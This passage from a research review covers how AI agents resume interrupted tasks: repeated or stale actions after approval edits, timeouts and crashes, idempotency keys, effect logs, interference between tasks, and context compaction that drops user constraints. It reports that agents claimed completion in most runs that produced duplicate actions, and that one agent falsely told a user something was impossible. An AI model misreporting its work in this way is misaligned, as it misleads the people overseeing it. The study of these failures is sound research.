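Khan also tested what happens when someone changes an answer, this time with a live model. The agent paused for approval before using a tool. After approval, the tool ran once, and the separate record showed one action with the value 10. Khan then resumed from the same point with an edited decision, but LangGraph supplied the original one. The agent repeated its first reply word for word, and the tool ran again with the old value of 10.

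This failure occurred in all 80 repetitions, 40 with each of two Claude models. Khan also reproduced it without a model in all five LangGraph versions tested. LangGraph had saved the edited decision but looked up the original one when preparing the step. The model never received the edit, so a more capable model would have done no better. The harness caused the second action, which was both a repetition and a stale action.

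According to LangChain's current instructions, a developer can also revisit a decision by creating a new branch from an earlier checkpoint and running it, after which the request for approval appears again and waits for a new answer. Khan had instead sent the new answer directly to the old checkpoint. In the forum thread *How to time travel to before interrupt and resume with a different value?*, a reply about the JavaScript version of LangGraph recommends either branching or using a map that pairs each answer with a particular request. Khan tried such a map in the Python version, and it returned the old decision too.

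Even a branch that follows the new decision does not undo the original action. Khan's contract allows the action to happen once on each branch, since the user has asked for both. A manager who used a branch to change an approved payment from £500 to £300 would pay £800 in total, unless someone cancelled the first payment.

### When the agent cannot tell whether an action happened

A restart can also leave it unclear whether the model's last action happened, as with invoice 18. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied the same uncertainty by making agents' tool calls time out or return errors, rather than by pausing the agents.

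Li, a researcher at Microsoft, built six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The tasks included charging customers for an invoice and notifying the finance department, and the agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. Li introduced twelve kinds of fault and scored each run against a hidden ledger of what the services had done. The study covers 25,930 runs with nine models and four harnesses, one of them a minimal program written for the study.

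Some pairs of runs differed only in whether the service had carried out the action before the timeout. The agents received the same message in both runs of a pair, and nothing in their behaviour suggested they could tell the difference. The comparison therefore measures how well they handle uncertainty.

When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before trying again. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. Checking helped much less when the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, and the strongest models then duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They also duplicated it in 74% of runs in which the network delivered a request twice, a fault that produces no error message.

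The service's features greatly affected these last two faults. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets the service recognise a repeat and ignore it. Li ran four of the models with the original services, most of which did not accept keys, and again with keys available for every action that was unsafe to repeat. The table shows how often the models duplicated an action.

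| Fault | Original services | Keys available throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action completed, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch completed before a timeout | 25% | 0% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The choice of harness had little effect on duplicate rates, which were between 27% and 30% for three commercial or open-source command-line agents and 26% for the minimal program running the same models. This is consistent with Khan's findings, because Li's harnesses kept running throughout and never had to restore a checkpoint. However, developers often make a harness retry failed requests automatically, and when this happened without telling the model, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

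Added reliability rules mainly helped the weakest of the four models. Five sentences of advice raised its share of fully correct runs from 59% to 67%, but changed the others' results by three percentage points at most. A software guard, which checked before retries and attached keys where possible, raised the weakest model's share to 76%. With another model, GPT-6 Sol, the guard increased duplicates from 50% to 71% when a request was still on its way. The model had been told that the guard would check before any retry, and it then asked a person for help less often, although the guard's check could not detect a delayed request either.

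The basic instruction to act exactly once also helped. When Li removed it for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. The agents' own reports were unreliable. In 90% of runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Recovery after a crash

Whereas Li introduced faults deliberately, Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for naturally occurring ones in recorded runs of AppWorld. In this set of simulated apps, agents write code to shop, send messages and manage files. One block of code might add an item to a shopping cart, create an address and place an order. If the code crashes while placing the order, the first two changes remain. The agent receives an error message, rewrites the code and runs it again.

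These failures were crashes caused by errors in the agents' own code, not by human interruptions. The results therefore show only how agents recover from half-finished work after a crash.

Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 possible cases and compared the apps' databases before the crash, after it and at the end of the run. They confirmed that some changes had taken effect in 145 cases and could determine the outcome of 143. Recovery was harmful in 30 of these, or 21%. Older models, which caused harm more often, made up half the sample but nearly three-quarters of the full collection. Adjusting for this difference gives an estimated rate of 24.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

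Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated an action, four destroyed existing data and six made a wrong new change. In some runs, the agent emptied a shopping cart the user had already filled, ordered the wrong product or saved the text of a message as a street address. A search for repeated calls found 75% of the duplications in the wider sample but only 41% of all harm, because it misses harmful actions that are not repeats.

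The study has no matched control, and Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that an agent might have ordered the wrong product even without a crash. The sample is also narrow. Nearly all of the 143 confirmed cases involved the shopping app, and one small model accounted for 77 of them. Only nine of the 200 sampled cases came from models released in 2026.

### Checking before a retry

The simplest precaution is to check whether the action happened before trying it again. The agent can search the mail service for invoice 18 and send it only if it is missing. This works when the service's records are up to date and the original request is no longer pending.

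Li proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a correct result. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent cannot use a key. If the request was lost, the agent must resend it to finish the task. Let T be the longest the agent takes to resend it, and λ the delay before a completed payment appears in the service's records. Now suppose the request instead takes effect after a delay longer than T + λ. Until then, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it sends the payment again and both payments go through.

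Waiting before the check solves the problem if the service guarantees a maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes produced correct results in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting one hour produced correct results in only 84%.

An unreliable way to check whether an action was completed can be worse than having no way to check. When a fault left an action partly or fully completed, agents duplicated 31% of the actions they could check only in delayed records, compared with 13% of those they could not check at all. The strongest models usually asked a person when they had no way to check.

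### Idempotency keys

If an agent attaches a key to a request, it can resend the request without knowing whether the first one succeeded. For example, it might give a payment the key "invoice-18-payment". The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result without paying again. This also prevents duplicate payments when a request is delayed or the network delivers it twice.

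The retry must carry the same key as the original request. In Li's tests with delayed requests, reusing the key never produced a duplicate. When the first request had no key, 68% of retries produced a duplicate. The agent made up a new key in two cases, and both retries produced duplicates.

Inventing new keys was a bigger problem in a small trial by Trofimov and Novikov, in which a local model had to label each action itself as it rewrote its code after a crash. Requiring labels did not detectably reduce harm across 17 cases, because the model often gave a repeated action a new label. Li's agents were mostly stronger models retrying a single request, which is easier than tracking several actions while rewriting a program. Both studies suggest that the harness should keep the key, since it can store the key before the request goes out and reuse it after a restart.

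Keys also cause a problem when a request needs correcting. Li's billing service, like the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. An agent told to change a £500 payment to £300 therefore needs a new key, and the service will treat the new request as a separate payment. Many services do not accept keys at all. In Li's original setup, only two of the eleven kinds of request that were unsafe to repeat accepted them, and the proportion may be lower in real systems.

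### Effect logs

An effect log is the harness's own list of the actions it has carried out and their results. After a restart, the harness can look up a completed action instead of repeating it. Khan tested DBOS, which works this way, on a similar task. DBOS passed every test, including the one with an edited decision, but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval.

The log and the outside service are separate, so a crash can leave them inconsistent. If the harness logs a payment after making it, a crash in between can leave a completed payment unrecorded. If it logs the payment first, the log may list a payment that never happened. After restarting, the harness has to check with the service or resend the request with its original key.

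A log also cannot show whether a repeated action is a mistake. Trofimov and Novikov calculated what would have happened if the harness had blocked every call that matched an earlier successful one. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the harness compared the calls. It would also have blocked required actions in 30 cases, such as when the agent had to add a product to the cart again after emptying it.

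## AI agents returning to a task after other work

An agent can lose its place in a task even when nothing has crashed and all its actions are on record. If it does other work before returning, its context contains material from both tasks, and it has to pick out the requirements and results that belong to the one it is resuming. *Switch-SWE*, a test of programming agents that Chang and colleagues published in November 2026, is the closest machine counterpart to the experiments on people.

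### Coding tasks mixed with other unfinished work

Chang and colleagues built 200 tasks from the histories of 19 Python software projects. The first request in a task usually comes from a problem report, and later requests come mostly from reviewers' comments on the proposed fix. The finished code has to satisfy all of the requests. In one task, the agent has to add a compact way to save a software label, then make it possible to restore the label from three formats, and finally ensure that a failed restoration leaves the existing label unchanged.

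Each agent worked on every task twice, once without interruption and once interrupted by requests from four other tasks in the same project. A typical interrupted session contained 22 requests, and the agent returned to the main task three times. Every message named the folder for the current task, so the agent did not have to remember which task came next. But it received no summary of its earlier work and had to work out its progress from the conversation and the half-finished code.

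The table shows the percentage of the 200 tasks in which the agent's final code passed all the required tests.

| Model | Harness | Uninterrupted | With other work | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 53.5 | 41.5 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 52.5 | 38.0 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode | 49.0 | 43.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | KimiCode | 48.0 | 34.5 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | OpenCode | 46.5 | 31.5 | 15.0 |
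| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 41.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini CLI | 29.5 | 23.0 | 6.5 |

Each agent attempted each version of a task only once, so the figures for individual agents are uncertain. GLM-5.3's fall of 6 points, for instance, amounts to 12 tasks. But all seven agents did worse with interruptions, so the average fall of 11.5 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

GLM-5.3 had the best result with interruptions, but it seems to have done much less of the other work. In an average interrupted session, its harness called the model 164 times, and 95 of those calls were for requests that returned it to the main task. The other 69 calls covered the first request, the final submission and all its work on the four other tasks. DeepSeek, which used the same harness, made 282 calls for those same parts of the session. GLM-5.3 may therefore have had milder interruptions, so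 its small fall is not clear evidence that it resumes tasks better.

### An unfinished requirement and a confused submission

Chang and colleagues also read the records of individual sessions and found two recurring problems. Some agents lost track of what they had done on the main task, and some confused it with the other tasks.

DeepSeek lost track of a requirement while working on Click, a library for building command-line programs. For some options, a default of "true" should mean "use this option's stored value", but for a simple yes-or-no option it should just mean yes. A later request extended the rule to defaults that the program calculates as it runs. In the uninterrupted session, the agent applied one check to both kinds of default and passed every test. In the interrupted session, it added the check for calculated defaults but not for ordinary ones, so some yes-or-no options still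 got the wrong value. The code passed only three of the seven tests of new behaviour.

The agent did the later step and left the earlier one incomplete, which looks like an omission. But the mistake may have begun before the interruption, because the agent had already treated the earlier requirement as finished when it left the task. It was hard to notice because the code passed all 732 tests of existing behaviour and the agent's own checks.

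GPT-5.6 Sol was interrupted while working on Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. It returned to the correct folder and made the repair, but then lost track of which work to submit. It inspected the changes in all five folders and failed to produce a usable submission for the main task. Without interruptions, its submission passed all 13 tests.

Agents resumed other tasks successfully. On NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, DeepSeek passed all 66 tests whether or not it was interrupted. It had to build three features in turn, each relying on the one before, and it preserved the records that the earlier features needed.

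Half-finished code, like the nurse's full syringe, shows that somebody has done a step, but it helps less in finding a requirement that the code only partly meets. Chang and colleagues do not report how many failures fit each pattern, and a single pair of sessions can differ by chance, so the examples illustrate possible causes but do not show how common those causes are.

### Longer contexts and time limits

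The longer context could explain some of the fall in Switch-SWE. Interrupted sessions processed between 3 and 12 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones. Even the requests that resumed the main task used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as a whole uninterrupted session. Most agents made about the same number of model calls in both cases, so their models were processing more text at each step.

A longer input can by itself make a model less accurate. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested five older models by inserting irrelevant text between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, a small Llama model could still repeat 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Inserting blank spaces also reduced accuracy in many cases,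 even though they contain nothing to confuse with the problem. The effect varied by model. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell by 7.0 points, while Gemini's rose by 6.2.

A better control would give the agent the same other tasks but let it finish them before starting the main one. The context would be about as long, but the agent would never have to return to an unfinished task. Ali, Allgeuer and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Robots Can Multitask Too*, using a system that chose actions for a robot. The five tasks included sorting objects into boxes and stacking coloured cubes, and they switched off the robot's arms to test only the choice of actions. The system did each task alone, did all five back to back, or paused each one halfway and resumed it after working on the others.

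The table below shows success rates averaged over the five tasks. The memory in the last two rows is a separate record of each task, which the system used to remind the model of the goal and the progress so far.

| System | Alone | Back to back | Paused and resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 46% | 51% |
| Llama 3 | 93% | 49% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 with memory | not tested | 97% | 94% |
| Llama 3 with memory | not tested | 98% | 92% |

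GPT-3.5 did about as badly when it finished each task before starting the next as when it left tasks halfway, so its difficulty seems to have come from handling several tasks in one conversation. Llama 3 did much worse when it had to resume, which looks like an effect of the interruption. But its context held only half as much text as GPT-3.5's, and Ali and colleagues report that it failed mainly because it lost the task instructions as the interaction grew longer. Both models are far out of date, so the experiment is more useful as a design for Switch-SWE to follow than as a guide to how current agents would perform.

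Time limits are another possible cause. According to the main text of Switch-SWE, agents had 15 minutes per request and up to three extensions per session, but an appendix appears to allow three extensions per request. If the limit was per session, an agent could have used up its extensions on the other tasks and run out of time on the main one. Chang and colleagues counted unfinished sessions as failures, so some of the fall could be due to lack of time.

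### Interference from earlier tasks

The content of a long history matters as well as its length. Most research on "task interference" in language models concerns switching to a new task, not resuming an old one. In these studies, the model completes several examples of one task and then receives a question from another.

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, made the first formal study of this effect. After six exchanges about summarizing text, GPT-4 was 7.6% less accurate on abstract algebra than with no conversation history, and a small Mistral model was 22.6% less accurate. But after six exchanges about classifying film reviews, the Mistral model did 12.2% better. The researchers expected the harm to depend on how different the two tasks were, but found only a weak relationship.

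*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) tested four models that can read both text and images, comparing their scores after examples of a different task with their scores after the same number of examples of the same task. This controls for the length of the history, which a comparison with an empty history would not. After five text-only exchanges, the models' scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after five examples of the image task. Switching from images to text lowered scores by at most 8%.

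This control has a different weakness. Examples of the same task show the model what kind of answer the test requires, so part of the gap comes from losing those examples. For some image questions, GPT-4.1 mini's answers grew from an average of 1.7 words to 3.7 after a history of text questions. In one case, a model replied "Yes, the leaves are large" when the reference answer was "yes". The model may have understood the image but answered in the wrong format.

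More serious errors occur when details from earlier work enter a later answer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked for code using one method of data analysis and later asked for a different one. The model kept a setting that belonged only to the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed its earlier reply from the history, it wrote the code correctly.

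Similar items in a model's history can interfere with one another even when the length of the history stays the same. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of outdated values rose, even when the input length stayed constant. Most errors were values that had been correct earlier in the stream. Instructions to ignore the old values helped little.

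The order of the updates also mattered. Accuracy declined gradually from the start when updates to different categories were mixed, but when they arrived one category at a time, it stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates and then collapsed. This suggests that mixing several streams of work can make recall harder even if the amount of material is the same, although remembering a list of values is much simpler than resuming a programming task.

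In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) ran a similar test, asking 39 models for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model was better overall at recalling the first value, though the difference varied greatly between models and was small for Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, in comparable experiments on people, new material usually disrupts memory of old material more than the reverse.

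If the same bias affects agents, they should remember a task's original request better than later changes to it. The Click session does not fit this pattern, because DeepSeek carried out the later request and neglected part of the earlier one. But the later request added to the earlier one, whereas in the memory test each new value replaced the last. The test therefore resembles a corrective interrupt more than a diversion.

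### Nearby and distant code

Chang and colleagues divided their 200 tasks by where in the project the interrupting work took place. In 100 tasks, the main task and each interrupting task required changes to different files in at least one shared folder. In the other 100, they shared no folder. The success rate fell by an average of 8.1 points when the tasks shared a folder and 14.9 points when they didn't. The drop was larger without a shared folder for all seven agents, by between 3 points for Kimi K3 and 10 for GLM-5.3.

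Experiments on people found no reliable effect when an interruption used similar material, but people made fewer errors when it involved the step they had just completed. Work on nearby code might help an agent similarly, by leaving information in the context that is still useful when the agent returns. Chang and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. It need not conflict with the finding that similar values interfere, because two tasks can involve the same part of a program without having competing demands.

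The comparison does not prove that distance caused the larger fall, because the two groups contain different main tasks. Chang and colleagues selected those tasks partly based on how a set of agents had performed on them, so the groups may differ in ways that affect resumption. Success rates without interruption were similar, at about 45% for the nearby group and 47% for the distant one, so the fall probably doesn't reflect a simple difference in difficulty. But tasks that are equally hard without interruption can still differ in how many details an agent must recover when it returns. A stronger experiment would interrupt the same main task with nearby work in one session and distant work in another.

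### Giving each task its own history

To reduce the fall, Chang and colleagues extended the OpenCode harness to change what the model reads when it resumes a task. A model call separate from the programming work assigns each new request to a task. The harness then selects the earlier messages, actions and results for that task and leaves out those from unrelated tasks. If confidence in the match is below 0.8, it keeps the whole history to avoid omitting something important.

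The full version also keeps a record of each task's goal, requirements, completed work, remaining work and relevant files. The record distinguishes between what the user asked for, what a tool reported and what the agent merely said it had done. This matters in a case like Click, where an agent may wrongly believe it has met a requirement.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with and without these additions.

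| Version of OpenCode | DeepSeek, uninterrupted | DeepSeek, with other work | GLM-5.3, uninterrupted | GLM-5.3, with other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5 | 31.5 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| Selected history | 45.5 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 46.5 |
| Selected history and task record | 46.0 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 |

The full version raised DeepSeek's success rate in interrupted sessions by 15.5 points and GLM-5.3's by 5.5, which almost eliminated the effect of the interruptions. Selecting the history accounted for most of the gain. Results in uninterrupted sessions barely changed, so the additions did not simply make the agents better at programming.

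This is good evidence that the context caused much of the original fall, since the interrupting work still took place and the files were in the same condition. It does not separate the effect of length from that of interference, because leaving out other tasks makes the context both shorter and less confusing. A shortage of time is a less likely explanation because the extra model calls counted towards the same time limit, although shorter inputs may have saved some time elsewhere. Chang and colleagues designed the additions after studying failures on this benchmark and tested them with only two models in one harness, so other kinds of work may benefit less.

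*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to office work, using agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. It describes how an agent preparing both a sales report and an engineering report might be told to update "the Q4 spreadsheet" and choose the wrong one. The system gives complex operations to separate agents, each with its own context, and passes only the results back to the main agent.

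One standard agent completed two tasks (16.7%) when given 12, and four (8.7%) when given 46. The completion rates of two other agents fell by similar proportions. These rates are too low to provide much evidence about interference. The full system completed 15.2% of the 46 tasks, compared with 4.3% for the standard version of the same agent, but the largest gain came from learning from earlier successful attempts, not from keeping tasks separate.

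### Voice agents that do not return to their report

An agent can lose its place even when its history is short. In the voice-agent tests by He and colleagues, the interrupted task was a spoken report with only five items. The table shows how often each agent resumed after a request to pause and after a follow-up question, and the percentage of items the agent never delivered in full.

| Agent | Resumed after pause | Resumed after question | Items omitted after pause | Items omitted after question |
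|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 7% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% | 6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% | 43% | 66% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% | 8% | 61% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% | 78% | 80% |

GPT Realtime 2 never resumed its report after a question and omitted 80% of the items, which suggests that the user typically interrupted after about a fifth of them. If other agents also omitted about 80% of a report whenever they failed to resume, those failures would account for most of the items that GPT Live, Grok and GPT Realtime 1.5 omitted after questions.

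Gemini, by contrast, usually went back to the right task but not to the right place in it. It failed to resume after 10% of pauses, which would explain the loss of only about 8% of the items, but it omitted 43%, so most of the missing items must come from reports that it did resume. The eye-tracking study of intensive-care nurses could not distinguish between failing to return to a task and returning to the wrong place in it.

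He and colleagues did not measure repetition separately. They counted a full restart as a failure to resume, even if the user eventually heard every item. Their results may reflect differences between the harnesses as well as the models, because GPT Live used its own continuous audio connection, while the other four shared a simulated clock that could pause.

Gemini may have made these omissions because it did not know how much of its speech the user had heard. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by giving models a conversation history that ended exactly where the user interrupted. The conversations followed fixed procedures, such as processing an insurance claim, and another model judged whether the next reply recovered properly. Across 27 versions of voice models and 428 interruptions, the share of acceptable recoveries ranged from 40% to 70%.

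Some of the worst results followed the slightest interruptions, such as a user saying "mm-hm" to show that they are listening. The agent should then finish its sentence, but OpenAI's models did this correctly in only 7% to 31% of cases. In one example, an assistant was about to return to a patient's registration but instead began a new sentence and jumped to a different stage of the procedure. Many of the failures may have been minor, because a reply also failed if it repeated a few words or acknowledged the "mm-hm". Google's Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in 62% to 68% of cases and its newer Gemini 3 models in 13% to 32%. Salimi and colleagues think that the skill is not inherently difficult and that developers have not trained their models enough in it.

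## Resuming from a summary or another agent's notes

An agent that returns to a long, mixed conversation has too much to read, but after compaction it may have too little, because the harness has replaced most of the conversation with a summary. An agent that takes over from another may have only half-finished files and some notes. After compaction or a handoff, the agent has to work out from a written account what has been done and what comes next.

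### How compaction loses a step

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most popular agents share. Before each call to the model, the harness checks whether the accumulated messages and tool results still fit in the context. If they don't, it usually asks a model to summarize them and replaces them with the summary. The next summary is based on that one and whatever the agent has done since, so a detail left out of one summary is lost unless the agent finds it somewhere else. Most harnesses keep the full history on disk, but summarizing it afresh for every message would be too slow and expensive. For a session of 800,000 tokens, the paper puts the price of each fresh summary at $13 and the delay at 26 minutes.

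The model writes the summary before anyone knows which details the agent will need. Suppose the invoice agent's harness compacts the history just after invoice 18. The summary could read "Invoices 1 to 18 processed, continue with the rest" whether the mail service confirmed that invoice or the request timed out. The agent then can't tell which happened, so it may omit invoice 18 or send it twice. Rules can disappear in the same way. If the user said not to bill customers who have disputed a charge, and the summary leaves this out, the agent resumes as if the user had never said it.

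A short enough summary must lose some information. A list of n steps, each done or not done, has 2ⁿ possible states. A summary of fewer than n bits has fewer than 2ⁿ possible forms, so at least two states must share the same summary. Tirmazi and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing compaction to a sender who can send a receiver only one message, before the receiver learns the question. The shortest summary that lets an agent answer a set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets the receiver do the same.

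Most procedures come nowhere near this limit, since the status of forty invoices fits in a line or two. But actual summaries can perform far worse than the limit allows. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. The answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for recording which items belong to a set, made far fewer errors at the same size.

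### Which instructions survive

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined what summaries leave out in practice. They took 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, each with at least one compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, then judged whether the next summary preserved each one. About 81% survived, but the losses were very uneven.

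| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to touch | Leave a particular file as it is | 36.8% |

With a second judge, a model from another developer, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and the contrast was the same. Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the agent can recover from its files. The agent can find a feature it has built by reading the code, but it can't tell from a file that it was told to leave that file alone.

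Losses also accumulate over repeated summaries. In another part of the study, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no code derived from the original or wrapped around it. Although agents were explicitly told to include constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models ranged from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about as well with frequent compaction as with little, so a test that scores only the finished program would not reveal the loss.

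This matters for corrective interrupts because many corrections concern how to work or what to leave alone. An employee who stops the invoice agent might tell it to wait for approval before each remaining invoice, or not to contact customers who have disputed a charge. Neither instruction changes anything in the mail service. If the next summary omits the correction, the agent can go back to its old behaviour, and each invoice it then sends in breach of the correction is a stale action. Salle and colleagues did not separate corrections from instructions users gave at the start, so the figures for corrections alone may be higher or lower.

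It is less clear how often a missing rule leads to a violation. Among the rules that became relevant again after compaction, agents broke 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%), a difference that could be due to chance. Compaction also did not cause all the violations. In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule while rebuilding two of the programs, it did so before the first summary.

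### A settled decision reopened

An agent can also remember its task but forget a decision about how to do it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) analyses one such case. A user asked a coding agent running Qwen3.8-27B for an extension to fix the stray line breaks and spaces in text copied from a terminal window. The agent found a way to intercept the program's own copy function and decided to use it, but its context was compacted before it had written any of the extension. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

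Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only the compaction method. They also ran it with compaction switched off as a matched control.

| Method | Runs that kept to the earlier plan |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Summary written by the model (the harness's default) | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, an automatic digest of the session | 12 of 35 |
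| Woolford and Suzuki's own method | 24 of 35 |

Their method keeps everything the user wrote and everything the agent wrote outside its private reasoning, word for word and in order, and shortens each tool call to a label. It does this without using a model to write a summary. It also tells the agent what is missing and gives it a tool for searching the full history. The method kept its advantage even when the researchers stopped the search tool from returning any of the agent's reasoning, the only place the agent had stated its decision. In that test, 40 of 70 runs kept to the plan, compared with 25 of 70 for the other two methods combined. The agent could apparently infer its decision from what it had said and done next, such as announcing that it would check how extensions connect to the terminal interface.

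In most of the runs that kept to the plan, the agent worked it out again from the program's code. Agents did this more reliably if they already had the idea in mind. Across all the compaction methods, agents that mentioned intercepting the copy function before re-reading the relevant file kept to the plan in 65 of 76 runs, compared with 38 of 86 for those that re-read it without having mentioned the idea. This resembles the combination of recall and reconstruction in later versions of the memory-for-goals model.

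In 26 of 35 default summaries, the model falsely stated as fact that the copy function was out of reach, although the agent had already resolved that doubt. Some agents then claimed to have confirmed this themselves. With Qwen, these false claims had no clear link to the outcome, since several agents overturned them within a few dozen steps. With GPT-6.1 Terra, every default summary presented the work so far as a finished investigation, and none of the 20 runs kept to the plan. The researchers' method, again without access to the reasoning, succeeded in 14 of 20 runs.

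Woolford and Suzuki used a single session, chosen because compaction had gone wrong in it, and one of the methods is their own. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often compaction reverses a decision in general, but the comparison with uncompacted runs shows that compaction caused the reversals in this case.

### Re-checking results that are still in memory

People who repeat a step have usually misremembered which one they did last, but agents sometimes repeat a step despite having an accurate record of it. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 question-answering tasks that drew on files, databases, documents and the web. In the compacted condition, the model rewrote a short working memory after every step, listing the goal, the work done, the values it had computed with their evidence, and whatever was still open.

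On DataClaw, a set of business questions, most models still had 92% to 100% of their computed values in memory after each rewrite. Agents of every type still repeated more actions with compaction than without it. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, 81% of the repeats re-checked a value that was still in memory. With compaction, GPT-5.5 made 100 or more model calls in 42% of its DataClaw runs, which it never did without compaction, and costs rose eightfold. On one question, GPT-5.5 normally took five to seven calls to find which of four stock exchanges had the highest average market value among mining firms. With compaction, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call and then performed about 300 more actions verifying it.

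Sourati and colleagues attribute these loops to models that treat their own results as unreliable. Compaction changed average accuracy by two percentage points at most, so the re-checking mainly wasted time and money. Repeating a step would do more damage if the step had a side effect.

### Removing entries without a source

A summary can also mislead by adding things. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected the summary instructions of 29 agent systems and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. A model following such instructions plans as well as records, and the agent later receives the plans and the facts in the same list. In one test, a user asked an agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a plan to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the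 friend had not asked for.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool result, and 3 contradicted a tool result. Across all the summaries they analysed, 68% of the entries under "Open TODOs" had no source in the tool results or the previous summary, compared with 3% of exact identifiers such as names and numbers.

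Their remedy, source-judged compaction, adds a check after each summary:

1. The harness splits the summary into separate entries and retrieves the tool results that seem relevant to them.
2. A small model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary.
3. The harness deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others exactly as they were.
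4. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also feeds into the next compaction.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts. Both benchmarks use simulated office or personal apps.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Source-judged summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
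| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The check recovered about 40% to 70% of the loss from compaction in the first three rows. Compaction caused no loss in the fourth. The choice of judge matters, because when the model that wrote the summary also judged it, results fell below those of the ordinary summary in three of the four cases.

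The check tests where an entry came from, not whether it is correct. Entries without a source were correct 90.6% of the time, almost as often as entries with one (92.2%), so the harness deletes many accurate entries. This did little harm in these tests because the user's original instruction stayed in context. But if the user sends a correction mid-task and compaction removes that message, the entry recording it has no tool result as its source, and the harness could delete the only remaining trace of the correction. Min and Chen note that earlier user messages would have to count as sources in such sessions, which they have not tested.

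### Taking over another agent's work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much effort an agent taking over another's unfinished task spends finding out what happened earlier. They had a Qwen model start 75 programming tasks and stopped it after its first code edit, its first test result and, where there was one, its first edit after a failed test. At each of the resulting 181 handoff points, a second agent received the half-finished files, either alone or with one of three records: the complete log, a prose summary, or structured notes with fixed headings such as changed files, test evidence and remaining uncertainty.

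The table shows the percentage of handoffs that ended with the task solved and, in brackets, the median number of actions and tool results the second agent needed.

| Second agent | Files only | Complete log | Prose summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
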